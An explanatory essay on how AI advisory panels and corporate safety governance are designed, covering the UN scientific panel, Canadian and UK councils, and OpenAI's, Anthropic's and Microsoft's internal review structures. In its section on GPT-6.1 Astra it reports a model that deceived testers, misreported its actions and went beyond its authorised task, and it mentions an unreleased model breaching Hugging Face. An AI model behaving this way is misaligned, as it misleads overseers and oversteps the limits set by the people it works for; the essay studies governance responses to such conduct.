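The EU attached its Scientific Panel to a regulator, but many outside panels are not attached to one and must rely on their reports. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a useful example because its founding document is only four pages long and leaves several of the usual choices open.

### Who asks the questions

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires an annual summary report on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of non-military AI. The panel may also write shorter briefs on topics it chooses, without waiting for a government to ask a specific question.

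This leaves the scientists free to choose, but gives them a very broad subject. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covered seven areas in its preliminary report, including agriculture, human rights and child safety. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk most, without explaining how the panel had ranked its topics. The emphasis resembled the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Tucker and colleagues didn't doubt those members' integrity, but readers can't tell whether the panel weighed the topics against each other or wrote about what its members already study.

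Governments have more say in older bodies. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help define the questions for the UN's panels on climate change (the IPCC) and biodiversity (IPBES). They may avoid awkward ones. Whoever commissions a panel could write two or three questions, each tied to a decision someone has to make, and let the members add one of their own.

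### Choosing the members

The UN invited applications for five weeks in the autumn of 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to its *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people. Under the resolution, he had to look for outstanding expertise, balance regions and sexes, and choose no more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation.

The limit on nationality does little to control industry's influence. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and each country has two members. But Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at big US technology companies, which the rule allows as long as no more than two of them share a nationality or an employer. A cap on industry seats would limit industry's influence more directly.

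An earlier draft would have created two committees and divided one committee's 40 seats equally among the UN's regional groups, according to text in a response by the ICC (2025), a business organisation. The final version calls only for balance, which makes it easier to choose a strong candidate from a region that already has several members.

The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the United States voted against it and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it believed the expert nominated by Russia had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Voting on each name separately would have let governments reject one person without opposing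 the other 39, but would also have encouraged them to trade votes over candidates.

### Terms and pay

Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they don't represent their governments or employers. All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029, so the panel could lose all its experienced members at once unless the Assembly reappoints some. The earlier draft would have avoided this by giving the first members of one committee only two years. A smaller panel could draw lots to decide whose terms end first.

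The panel might not last until 2029. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027, after only two panel reports, as part of a wider review of digital cooperation. Members who expect that review have a reason to avoid annoying governments in the second report.

The resolution doesn't provide for pay, though it encourages donors to support travel for participants from developing countries. Unpaid work is easier for professors and company employees, who still receive their salaries, than for someone who runs a small charity or works for an hourly wage. A modest daily fee would widen the choice of members, and the government should pay it for all the panel's work, including work members start themselves.

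### Conflicts of interest

UN candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and appointed members must keep their declarations up to date. The resolution doesn't say who checks the declarations or what happens when someone has a conflict.

Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations of interest in the preliminary report. They compared how three other organisations handle them. The European Medicines Agency publishes members' forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations, set up a standing committee, and adopt rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion.

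Publication also protects members who have nothing to hide. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for a network of national academies, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are. Disclosure can be brief. At the end of their article, Tucker and colleagues state that Virginia Dignum, one of the five authors, served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. Their publisher adds that it has received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund is also a donor to the panel.

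Some governments may prefer to bar people who work for AI providers from membership, as the EU does for its panel. But only a handful of organisations have trained frontier models, so a ban also excludes many of the people who know how to do it. The panel can still invite company engineers to answer questions. If a panel does admit company employees as members, they should take no part in drafting or approving text about their employer's models.

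### The secretariat

Part-time members depend on staff to arrange meetings, collect evidence and keep the work moving. The General Assembly told Guterres to provide this support "within existing resources", so the panel got no new budget from the UN. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed, but Tucker and colleagues complain that the preliminary report doesn't give the amounts or any conditions. They suggest pooling donations so that no donor funds a particular piece of work.

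According to Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, governments didn't want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. UN agencies compete for money and for responsibility over AI, so governments preferred to draw on several. In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) and from UNESCO, which covers education, science and culture.

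The same three organisations had reviewed the candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work. But busy scientists often read what their staff give them, so the panel should choose its own lead writers and record who drafted each chapter.

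### The right to publish

The UN panel can publish its findings without anyone's approval, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has approved a sentence will find it harder to dismiss later, but the process is slow. Oweke puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years and IPBES's at three. A report on frontier AI would be badly out of date after six years. The UN panel finished its first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

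The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could change the wording of the panel's report by a two-thirds vote. This might win political support, but it would let the council remove a finding the scientists considered sound. A safer process would let governments comment on a draft, with their comments and the scientists' replies published together.

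A panel also needs a way to handle disagreements among its members. The resolution contains no rules of procedure, and before the panel started work, Britain's representative urged the members to agree on some and publish them. The preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point. Tucker and colleagues argue that this hides differences the panel is supposed to document. A minister would learn more from being told that ten members disagreed, and why, than from a sentence vague enough for all 40 to accept.

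### The first report and the Global Dialogue

The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, academics and civil society groups. The Dialogue has no regulatory power, but the panel must present its annual report there, so governments will at least hear about it.

The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. It attracted more than 4,000 participants and representatives from 170 countries (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The panel had launched its report on 1 July, so delegations had less than a week to study it.

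The report's main contribution was to bring existing research together for governments that can't test models themselves. The panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It also cited estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page, the report's central warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make big decisions, but it may be too late to act by the time they have it.

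Some of that research comes from AI companies or people close to them. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel criticises companies for assessing their own systems but relies on similar evidence for its claims about what AI can do. The panel could have marked each important figure as independent or company-supplied.

The panel's readers had different priorities. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills and infrastructure) first in written submissions before the Dialogue, while most other groups put safety first. The panel covered both, but a government that mainly wants computers and training may have little use for a long discussion of catastrophic risk.

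It's too early to say whether the report has changed policy. The Dialogue's co-chairs write only a summary of the discussion. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into that year's review.

### Whether a panel should recommend

The UN's previous group of AI experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, did recommend policy. Guterres convened it in 2023, and its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue open to all countries. Governments accepted both ideas that September, and the General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue within a year. A proposed UN fund for AI has moved more slowly, and in July 2026 the Assembly's president said it was too early to discuss figures. Governments may have found it easier to agree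 to two non-binding forums than to a fund that needs money.

The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, doesn't recommend policy. The 30 nations at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned it, and 96 experts published the first full edition in January 2025, according to the encyclopaedia entry *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio's group wrote the report with a secretariat from AISI, whose staff understand the subject but work for one of the governments that will use it.

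A separate panel of officials advises the writers. *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members* lists Amandeep Gill, who also coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, as a member. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. Because of these overlaps, agreement between the two reports would not be completely independent confirmation.

The best reason for a panel not to recommend policies is that governments with opposing policies can still use the same evidence. According to Mila, the AI institute Bengio founded, the UN panel's co-chairs described their report as a common baseline for governments everywhere. Scientists also have no special authority to decide how many job losses a safety rule justifies, which was a lesson of the BSE Inquiry. And if they don't promote a policy, it's harder to accuse them of bending the findings to support it. But the United States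 opposed the UN panel even though the panel's mandate is non-prescriptive.

The best reason for the panel to make recommendations comes from its own evidence dilemma. If governments have to act before the evidence is complete, they need help deciding what to do. Countries with large scientific services can work out the options themselves, but the panel is especially meant to help countries without them, which may receive a list of dangers and no guidance on where to start.

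Someone else may also make the recommendations that a panel leaves out. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He was entitled to say so, but the public could easily mistake this for the panel's conclusion. A panel's scientific findings can also include recommendations. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* quotes the panel as finding that stronger independent evaluation and common standards "are needed", but that depends partly on what people want to achieve.

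The most useful compromise for a panel that serves many governments is to assess the options without choosing one. It could estimate what mandatory testing, incident reporting or restricted access would each achieve, who would pay, and how confident its members are. A panel with a single client, such as the High-level Advisory Body, has more reason to make recommendations, because the client can ask what a recommendation means and then take responsibility for accepting or rejecting it.

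### Canada's four councils

In October 2026 Canada's Prime Minister, Mark Carney, set up an AI advisory council, and his office said he would play an "active role" in setting its agenda. According to AM800 CKLW's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'*, the Liberal government had already appointed at least three other AI councils. An older one gives technical advice to a minister, and another, launched in March, covers culture. A third, made up largely of labour unions, covers work and first met the Monday after Carney's council was announced.

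Specialised councils can hear from people a general one would miss. But the labour council might want protections that slow AI adoption, while part of the new council's job is to advise on "accelerating adoption". Carney's office says he will give particular attention to areas where departments' mandates overlap. The councils' mandates overlap too, so one official should compare their advice and tell ministers where it conflicts.

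Carney's involvement means the new council's advice will reach someone who can act on it, but he can leave out questions that might embarrass him. The council will advise on his government's AI strategy, and one of its members, Senator Thomas Pitfield, used to be his principal secretary. Other members include the AI governance researcher Gillian Hadfield, Bengio and the co-founder of a venture capital firm. The council will also advise on building up "national champions", so any member who invests in AI companies could gain from its advice.

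The council's advice may still be good, and Pitfield probably knows better than most outsiders what Carney's office can deliver. But the council could show its independence by publishing its agenda and choosing at least one topic each year without Carney's approval.

After the first Dialogue, the UN also launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that the commission left out civil society groups and academics. Sonia Livingstone, who sits on the UN's scientific panel, signed an open letter in protest. Members who serve in a personal capacity can criticise the organisation that appointed them, a freedom worth protecting in their terms of appointment.

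### Advising projects that are already under way

The UK Government Digital Service's outside panel, the Responsible AI Advisory Panel, works much closer to implementation. It first met in March 2026 and is running as a pilot. Its chair, Tennison (2026), explains in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* that it can advise ministers, the service's own AI team and individual projects. It has already worked with the developers of Gov Voice, an AI tool meant to make public services more efficient, and with programmes exploring AI tutors for pupils.

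Through this contact, the panel learns about problems that are hard to see from a minister's office. Tennison reports that public bodies often lack sets of questions that staff have answered well, so it is hard to check whether a chatbot's answers are right. A panel that only wrote about principles might have recommended "thorough testing" without learning that departments lacked the answers they needed to do it.

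The drawback is that members may later have to judge services they helped to shape. Departments could also present a conversation with the panel as an endorsement. Tennison tries to prevent this by stating that the panel "is not a governance body" and can't vouch for whether public bodies use AI responsibly. The panel plans to finish its initial term with an independent report. That report should name the projects the panel advised, so that readers can see where the panel might be judging its own suggestions.

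### How outside panels fail

A failing panel can look busy for a long time because it still holds meetings and publishes reports. The signs below usually appear before a bad decision.

| Failure | Sign | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| No question | The chapters match the members' specialities, and no official can name a decision that the report will inform | Agree on the question with the person who has to decide |
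| No staff | Drafts arrive late, or members mostly edit text written by the sponsoring ministry | Give the panel its own researchers and budget |
| No reader | No official attends the meetings or replies to the advice | Name an official who must answer |
| Balance put before competence | Outside experts have to write the technical chapters | Fill the seats that need rare knowledge first |

The UN panel is most exposed to the first problem because its mandate covers almost everything about civilian AI. It also risks the second, because it has to produce an annual report with part-time members and borrowed staff.

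A panel can lose a recipient of its advice when the government reorganises. In June 2026 Tennison listed ministers at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology among those her panel could advise, and the following month Andy Burnham broke up the department. A panel's terms should state who will receive its advice instead if that happens. SAGE's experience in the pandemic shows that scientists also need to learn what became of their work.

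The UN could look for both balance and competence because it had about 65 applicants for every seat. A small country may have only a few people who have ever tested a frontier model, and strict quotas could exclude all of them. It can first appoint two people with that experience, from abroad if necessary, and then use the remaining seats to bring in other regions, professions and points of view.

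## Dividing advice and decision inside an AI company

No outside panel can stop a company from releasing an AI model, and few government bodies can. The company decides, often while its competitors are preparing their own releases. So it matters who inside the company can warn against a launch and who has to listen.

Before each release, a company has to assign five jobs. Someone tests the model and writes down the results. Someone reads those results and recommends whether to release the model, and with which safeguards. A named person decides. Another person or group can overrule that decision. Afterwards, someone who took no part in the decision checks whether the company followed its own rules and whether the safeguards worked.

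A start-up with 30 employees can't give each job to a different person. At a minimum, someone other than the decision-maker, such as a board member, should do the final check.

### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI created its Safety Advisory Group in 2023 to bring together expertise from across the company. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the group works. Testers first run automated tests with thresholds the company fixed in advance, then send the group a report on what the model can do. The group can conclude that the model has reached a dangerous level of capability or that it hasn't, or it can ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders.

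The framework has two danger levels, "High" and "Critical", and covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. For these models, the group reads a second report, on the safeguards, and recommends release, more tests or stronger protection.

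OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the advisory group, which the company says has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

The group's main weakness is that the leadership it advises appoints its members and chair. Members serve one-year terms and need the leadership to reappoint them, so someone who advises against two profitable launches has reason to worry about losing their place. The board committee could appoint the members instead. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the framework didn't identify the members, so outsiders couldn't judge their expertise. But employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation,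 which makes it harder for managers to hide a warning.

The board committee is further removed from the launch schedule. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit side of OpenAI, says the committee belongs to its board and oversees safety throughout the organisation, including the commercial arm. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, and chief executive Sam Altman is no longer a member.

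When OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, it made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), one concession requires the new corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. This rule is stronger than most boards have, but directors can apply it only to decisions they hear about in time.

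### OpenAI's changes in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. It makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing the risks for EU purposes, so two boards may now have an interest in the same release. When it published the framework on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said that the older document remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

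The staff arrangements changed more. In July, OpenAI's safety department moved under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Chief research officer Mark Chen said the move would give safety engineers a say much earlier in development and launch decisions, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. According to the blogger Alex Goryachev, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which evaluated biological and cyber risks, and spread the work across other groups.

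Critics of separation usually want safety staff brought in earlier. Someone who joins at the design stage can prevent a problem that a later reviewer could only report. But safety staff may find it harder to delay a project when their own department shares responsibility for its progress. Glaese has shown that an executive with both roles can stop work. She says in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff couldn't proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

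In 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, by August 2026 the company had determined that a coming model, Astra, might already have reached that level for cyberattacks, and it was still rewriting the framework. A company could avoid this by requiring itself to finish the new rules before training its next model.

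OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, adds safety reviews at earlier stages. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. This closes a serious gap, because the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face in July was unreleased, and a review just before launch would have come too late. The company writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open whether the group sees all of them.

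### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic relies on a named executive, while OpenAI has a committee. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under that version, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before release.

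The officer had more power than OpenAI's advisers, who can only recommend. A chief executive would find it awkward to release a model without the officer's signature. But the officer also oversaw how the company carried out the policy, and so could not credibly judge afterwards whether a joint decision had been right.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to provide some of the missing independence. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the company's early description of the Trust as five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, who would elect a majority of its board within four years. Choosing directors gives the trustees power over the people who can dismiss the chief executive, but little influence over a model due for release next week.

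Anthropic gave the Trust more direct powers in 2026. According to the company's log of policy versions (Anthropic, 2023), the Trust has been able since 29 April to request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Anthropic must also get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and brief the Trust regularly. The approval requirement is useful because a company that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one.

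According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust must also approve going ahead when Anthropic justifies it partly by marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger its model adds to that already posed by other companies' models. A company in a hurry will find this argument tempting, since there is nearly always a competitor with weaker safeguards. OpenAI allows a similar argument if it can confirm what the competitor has done, acknowledges the change publicly and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Its framework doesn't require separate board approval.

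The same rewrite, in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The trustees can now examine a Risk Report more closely, but managers are bound by fewer commitments.

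| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Staff in several teams, and outsiders when OpenAI invites them | Staff |
| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the risk assessments |
| Decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy |
| Can overrule | The board | The board; the Trust must also approve some decisions based on marginal risk |
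| Checks afterwards | The board's safety committee, if it asks for reports | Outside reviewers of Risk Reports, approved by the Trust |

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October.

In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. It did not always report its actions accurately and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks. It had improved in other ways, such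 as giving up less often on hard tasks.

OpenAI's researchers tested the model and flagged the behaviour, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision. But neither Rai nor NDTV Profit reports what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether Altman or someone else made the decision, or whether the board committee reviewed it.

It isn't even clear which part of the company handled Astra's behaviour. Deception isn't one of the three dangers in the Preparedness Framework, although the framework calls for safeguards against models that ignore instructions. The advisory group may have treated the behaviour as a failed safeguard. Jain's department may equally have treated it as a product fault, in which case the group might never have had to make a recommendation.

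This makes Astra a weak test of OpenAI's arrangements. There is no public sign that the advisers objected while the chief executive wanted to go ahead, which would have been a harder test. If everyone agreed, we can learn little from the decision about the group's independence.

Scrapping Astra 6.1 did show that OpenAI would accept some commercial harm. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the news came the day before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He thinks OpenAI was probably right but objects to a private company making such a decision at all, because the next company may have the same test results and release its model anyway. Better internal advice doesn't address that objection.

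OpenAI could clear up the other uncertainties with a one-page note on what the group recommended, who decided and whether the board committee agreed. It already promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but that promise doesn't obviously cover shelved models, where the advisers may have had the most influence.

### Microsoft's committee and office

Microsoft assigned advice and implementation to separate bodies. It set up a committee called Aether in 2017 to advise senior leaders on hard questions about AI. Researchers and engineers from across the company took part while keeping their ordinary jobs. In 2019 Microsoft added an Office of Responsible AI, whose full-time staff write company-wide rules and review sensitive uses, such as a product that could affect someone's legal rights.

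The committee could influence decisions without any power to make them. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who helped to lead it, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales because of the committee's recommendations. But a part-time committee can't check hundreds of products or answer engineers' questions as they come up, so a company of Microsoft's size also needs a governance office.

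The office depends on people inside the product teams. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped designers turn the company's principles into features. The rules still existed, but fewer people were left to show designers how to follow them.

The office survived those cuts. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) describes it alongside a Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer. The council gives the rules the backing of executives who control products and budgets. Microsoft may have changed this arrangement since 2024.

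### Designing an ethics board

On 26 March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members were to meet four times that year. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

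The council had no clear power over anything Google did, and the dispute over its members hid this more basic problem. Google might have avoided the petition by publishing its selection criteria and consulting employees first, but it would still have needed to say which decisions the council could influence.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Ann-Katrin Reuel and Alexis Carlier, sets out five questions to answer before appointing anyone. It compares options without recommending any one model.

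Designing a board starts with its responsibilities, which could include advising the company's directors, reviewing releases, interpreting ethical principles or receiving complaints from whistleblowers. A board that takes on all of these but meets only four times a year will handle most of them badly. Reviewing releases is the most valuable job for a frontier company, but it requires members who can meet at short notice.

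An advisory body's legal form affects how easily managers can get rid of it. An internal committee sees more confidential material, but the chief executive can usually abolish it. An outside board can have a contract or a legal entity of its own. Meta set up a separate trust to fund its Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's social networks. The trust protects the board's funding, but the company still controls most of the information.

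A company setting up an advisory board has to decide who appoints its members, how long they serve, and who can remove them. Employees know the systems, while outsiders have less to lose by objecting. A mixed board gets the employees' knowledge and the outsiders' independence, provided that the employees can't outvote the outsiders on a release their own department wants.

The fourth question is how the board makes decisions and whether those decisions bind the company. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board that could only advise. In 2022 the company announced plans for drones armed with Tasers after a majority of the board had advised against a pilot. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Resignation worked there because it attracted publicity, but members can resign only once. A binding vote would be more dependable, but it would put part-time members in charge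 of decisions for which the company's directors are legally responsible. As a compromise, the chief executive could be allowed to reject the board's advice, but only in writing and with a copy to the directors.

A company can easily neglect the resources its board needs, which include pay, staff, and test results that arrive early enough to read. If members receive 200 pages the night before a launch, their approval means little because they haven't had time to read the material.

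### Three lines of defence

Even with an ethics board, no one is clearly responsible for the fifth job, checking afterwards. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Schuett suggests that AI companies borrow a model that banks and many other firms use to divide responsibility for risk.

The first line is the researchers and product teams, who manage the risks of what they build. The second line is the risk, compliance and safety specialists, who set standards and challenge the first line's judgements. An ethics board could also be part of this line. The third line is internal audit, whose staff work for the company but report to the board of directors. They check whether the other two lines do what they claim.

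Suppose a product team says its model refuses requests for help with hacking. A safety specialist in the second line tries to get round the refusals and decides whether the evidence is good enough. Months later, an auditor picks that release, asks for the original results and checks whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing them.

Schuett argues for internal auditors in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Without them, directors learn about risk mainly from the managers they oversee. Auditors could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of risk, and offer employees somewhere to take concerns.

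In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its scaling policy and found several lapses, including a round of evaluations completed three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that each lapse posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Anthropic had therefore judged its own breach and then relaxed the rule it had broken. It deserves credit for publishing the lapses, and the longer interval may have been sensible, but an internal auditor could have given the directors a second opinion.

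Critics object that three lines produce a lot of paperwork but little safety. Engineers fill in forms for the second line, the second line writes summaries for the third, and each group assumes another will catch the dangerous mistake. Evidence from banking gives this objection some support. After the financial crisis, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) found that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities were blurred, and risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue.

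Schuett accepts that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only as well as auditors can spot bad practice. An auditor trained in finance may confirm that a safety report exists without noticing that the test behind it was too easy.

A company can reduce the paperwork by auditing a few releases thoroughly. The auditors could rerun one important test, interview the people who ran it, and ask whether any recommendation had changed a launch. They would need someone who has tested models, borrowed from another company if necessary. If two years of audits have changed nothing, the board should find out whether the company is unusually careful or the auditors are checking the wrong things.

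### Checks by outsiders

Internal auditors still depend on the company for their jobs. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed third-party evaluators. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

Most outside testers get a nearly finished model for a limited time. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and could watch a model during training and while employees use it. That would have been valuable at OpenAI in July, when the trouble began well before any release. But embedded evaluators may come to think like the company's staff, so their employer should rotate them regularly.

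The main question is who can take the access away. Both pledges are voluntary, so the company can restrict what an evaluator sees or end the arrangement unless a contract prevents this. OpenAI's existing framework gives the company broad discretion, because it promises independent evaluations only when OpenAI thinks a model warrants them and they are "available and feasible". Anthropic has a better starting point, since its trustees must approve the reviewers of its Risk Reports. It could also require the trustees' approval to choose or dismiss embedded evaluators.

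A good contract would run for a fixed period and list the models and records the evaluator may see. Only the board's safety committee or, at Anthropic, the trustees could end it early. The evaluator would be free to announce that access had ended, even if the reasons had to stay confidential. Otherwise the public may learn of it only from a newspaper, as with Claude Mythos 5.1.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, though a federal task force is to implement it.

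OpenAI already has a board committee for safety, so the external auditor could make more difference there. Much depends on who hires the auditor, because a chief executive who can replace the auditor may do so after a critical report. Since 2002, US law has required listed companies to let the board's audit committee choose the financial auditor. The rule followed scandals in which auditors had grown too close to the managers who paid them. AI companies could apply the same rule without waiting for legislation.

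## Staffing the body

Experts in frontier AI are scarce, so a new body should work out which ones it needs before it starts advertising.

### From tasks to people

A list of tasks is a better starting point for staffing than an organisation chart. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by AISI's director, describes a year of work that no single profession could do alone. Staff tested models, ran a persuasion study with over 76,000 participants, and built testing software that other governments use. They also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find weaknesses in safeguards, and ran exercises to prepare officials for a crisis.

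| People | What they do | What goes wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluators | Design tests and interpret results | The body repeats the companies' own figures |
| Domain scientists, such as biologists and hackers | Judge whether a model's answer would work in practice | Testers mistake a fluent answer for a dangerous one, or the reverse |
| Engineers | Build test systems and keep them running | Nobody can repeat the results, and a model may fail only because the software did |
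| Lawyers | Negotiate access and check what the law allows | A company can block publication, or ministers can't lawfully follow the advice |
| Policy officials | Find out what ministers have to decide | Good findings arrive too late or answer a different question |
| Former inspectors and programme managers | Say whether people could carry out a proposal | Rules that look sound fail in ordinary use |

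A small body can borrow some of these people. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests funding for 34 new posts at CAISI, the US testing centre. Of these, 29 are technical, including five AI evaluations scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. The other five are a programme manager, an analyst and three support staff. No job title mentions biology or law, although the money is partly for testing chemical and biological threats.

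NIST has a separate biotechnology programme with the equivalent of 140 full-time staff, so CAISI could ask it for help. Borrowing biologists works for occasional questions, but their own managers decide when they are free. The number of staff available to borrow can also shrink. CyberScoop reports that NIST has lost more than 700 positions since President Trump returned to office.

CAISI doesn't inspect companies, so it can do most of its work without inspectors. But one of the new posts is for an "AI standards architect", who would benefit from talking to someone who has checked whether a company was following a standard.

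### Budgets and headcounts

AISI has about eight times as much money as CAISI, but the published figures for both are easy to misread.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million (about $88 million) | More than 100 technical staff, plus other teams | June 2026 |
| CAISI | $10 million | Some of the 82 full-time equivalents in NIST's whole AI programme | Fiscal year 2026 |

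The EU AI Office doesn't fit this comparison well. Its staff also enforce a law, so its budget and headcount would measure something different.

The £66 million annual budget figure comes from the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *About* page. Mint reports that AISI got £240 million from the government in 2025. That would last more than three and a half years at £66 million a year, so it is probably a multi-year settlement that includes the annual budget, in which case adding the two would count the same money twice.

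In May 2026 a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express put AISI's total government backing at £360 million. This happens to equal the £240 million plus the extra £120 million that ministers announced in October, five months after the article appeared. The article's total may include money from before 2025.

The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* doesn't give a spending period for the additional £120 million. If AISI spent it evenly over three years, its yearly budget would rise to £106 million. If AISI had to spend it all in one year, it would have £186 million that year and probably couldn't hire quickly enough to use the money well.

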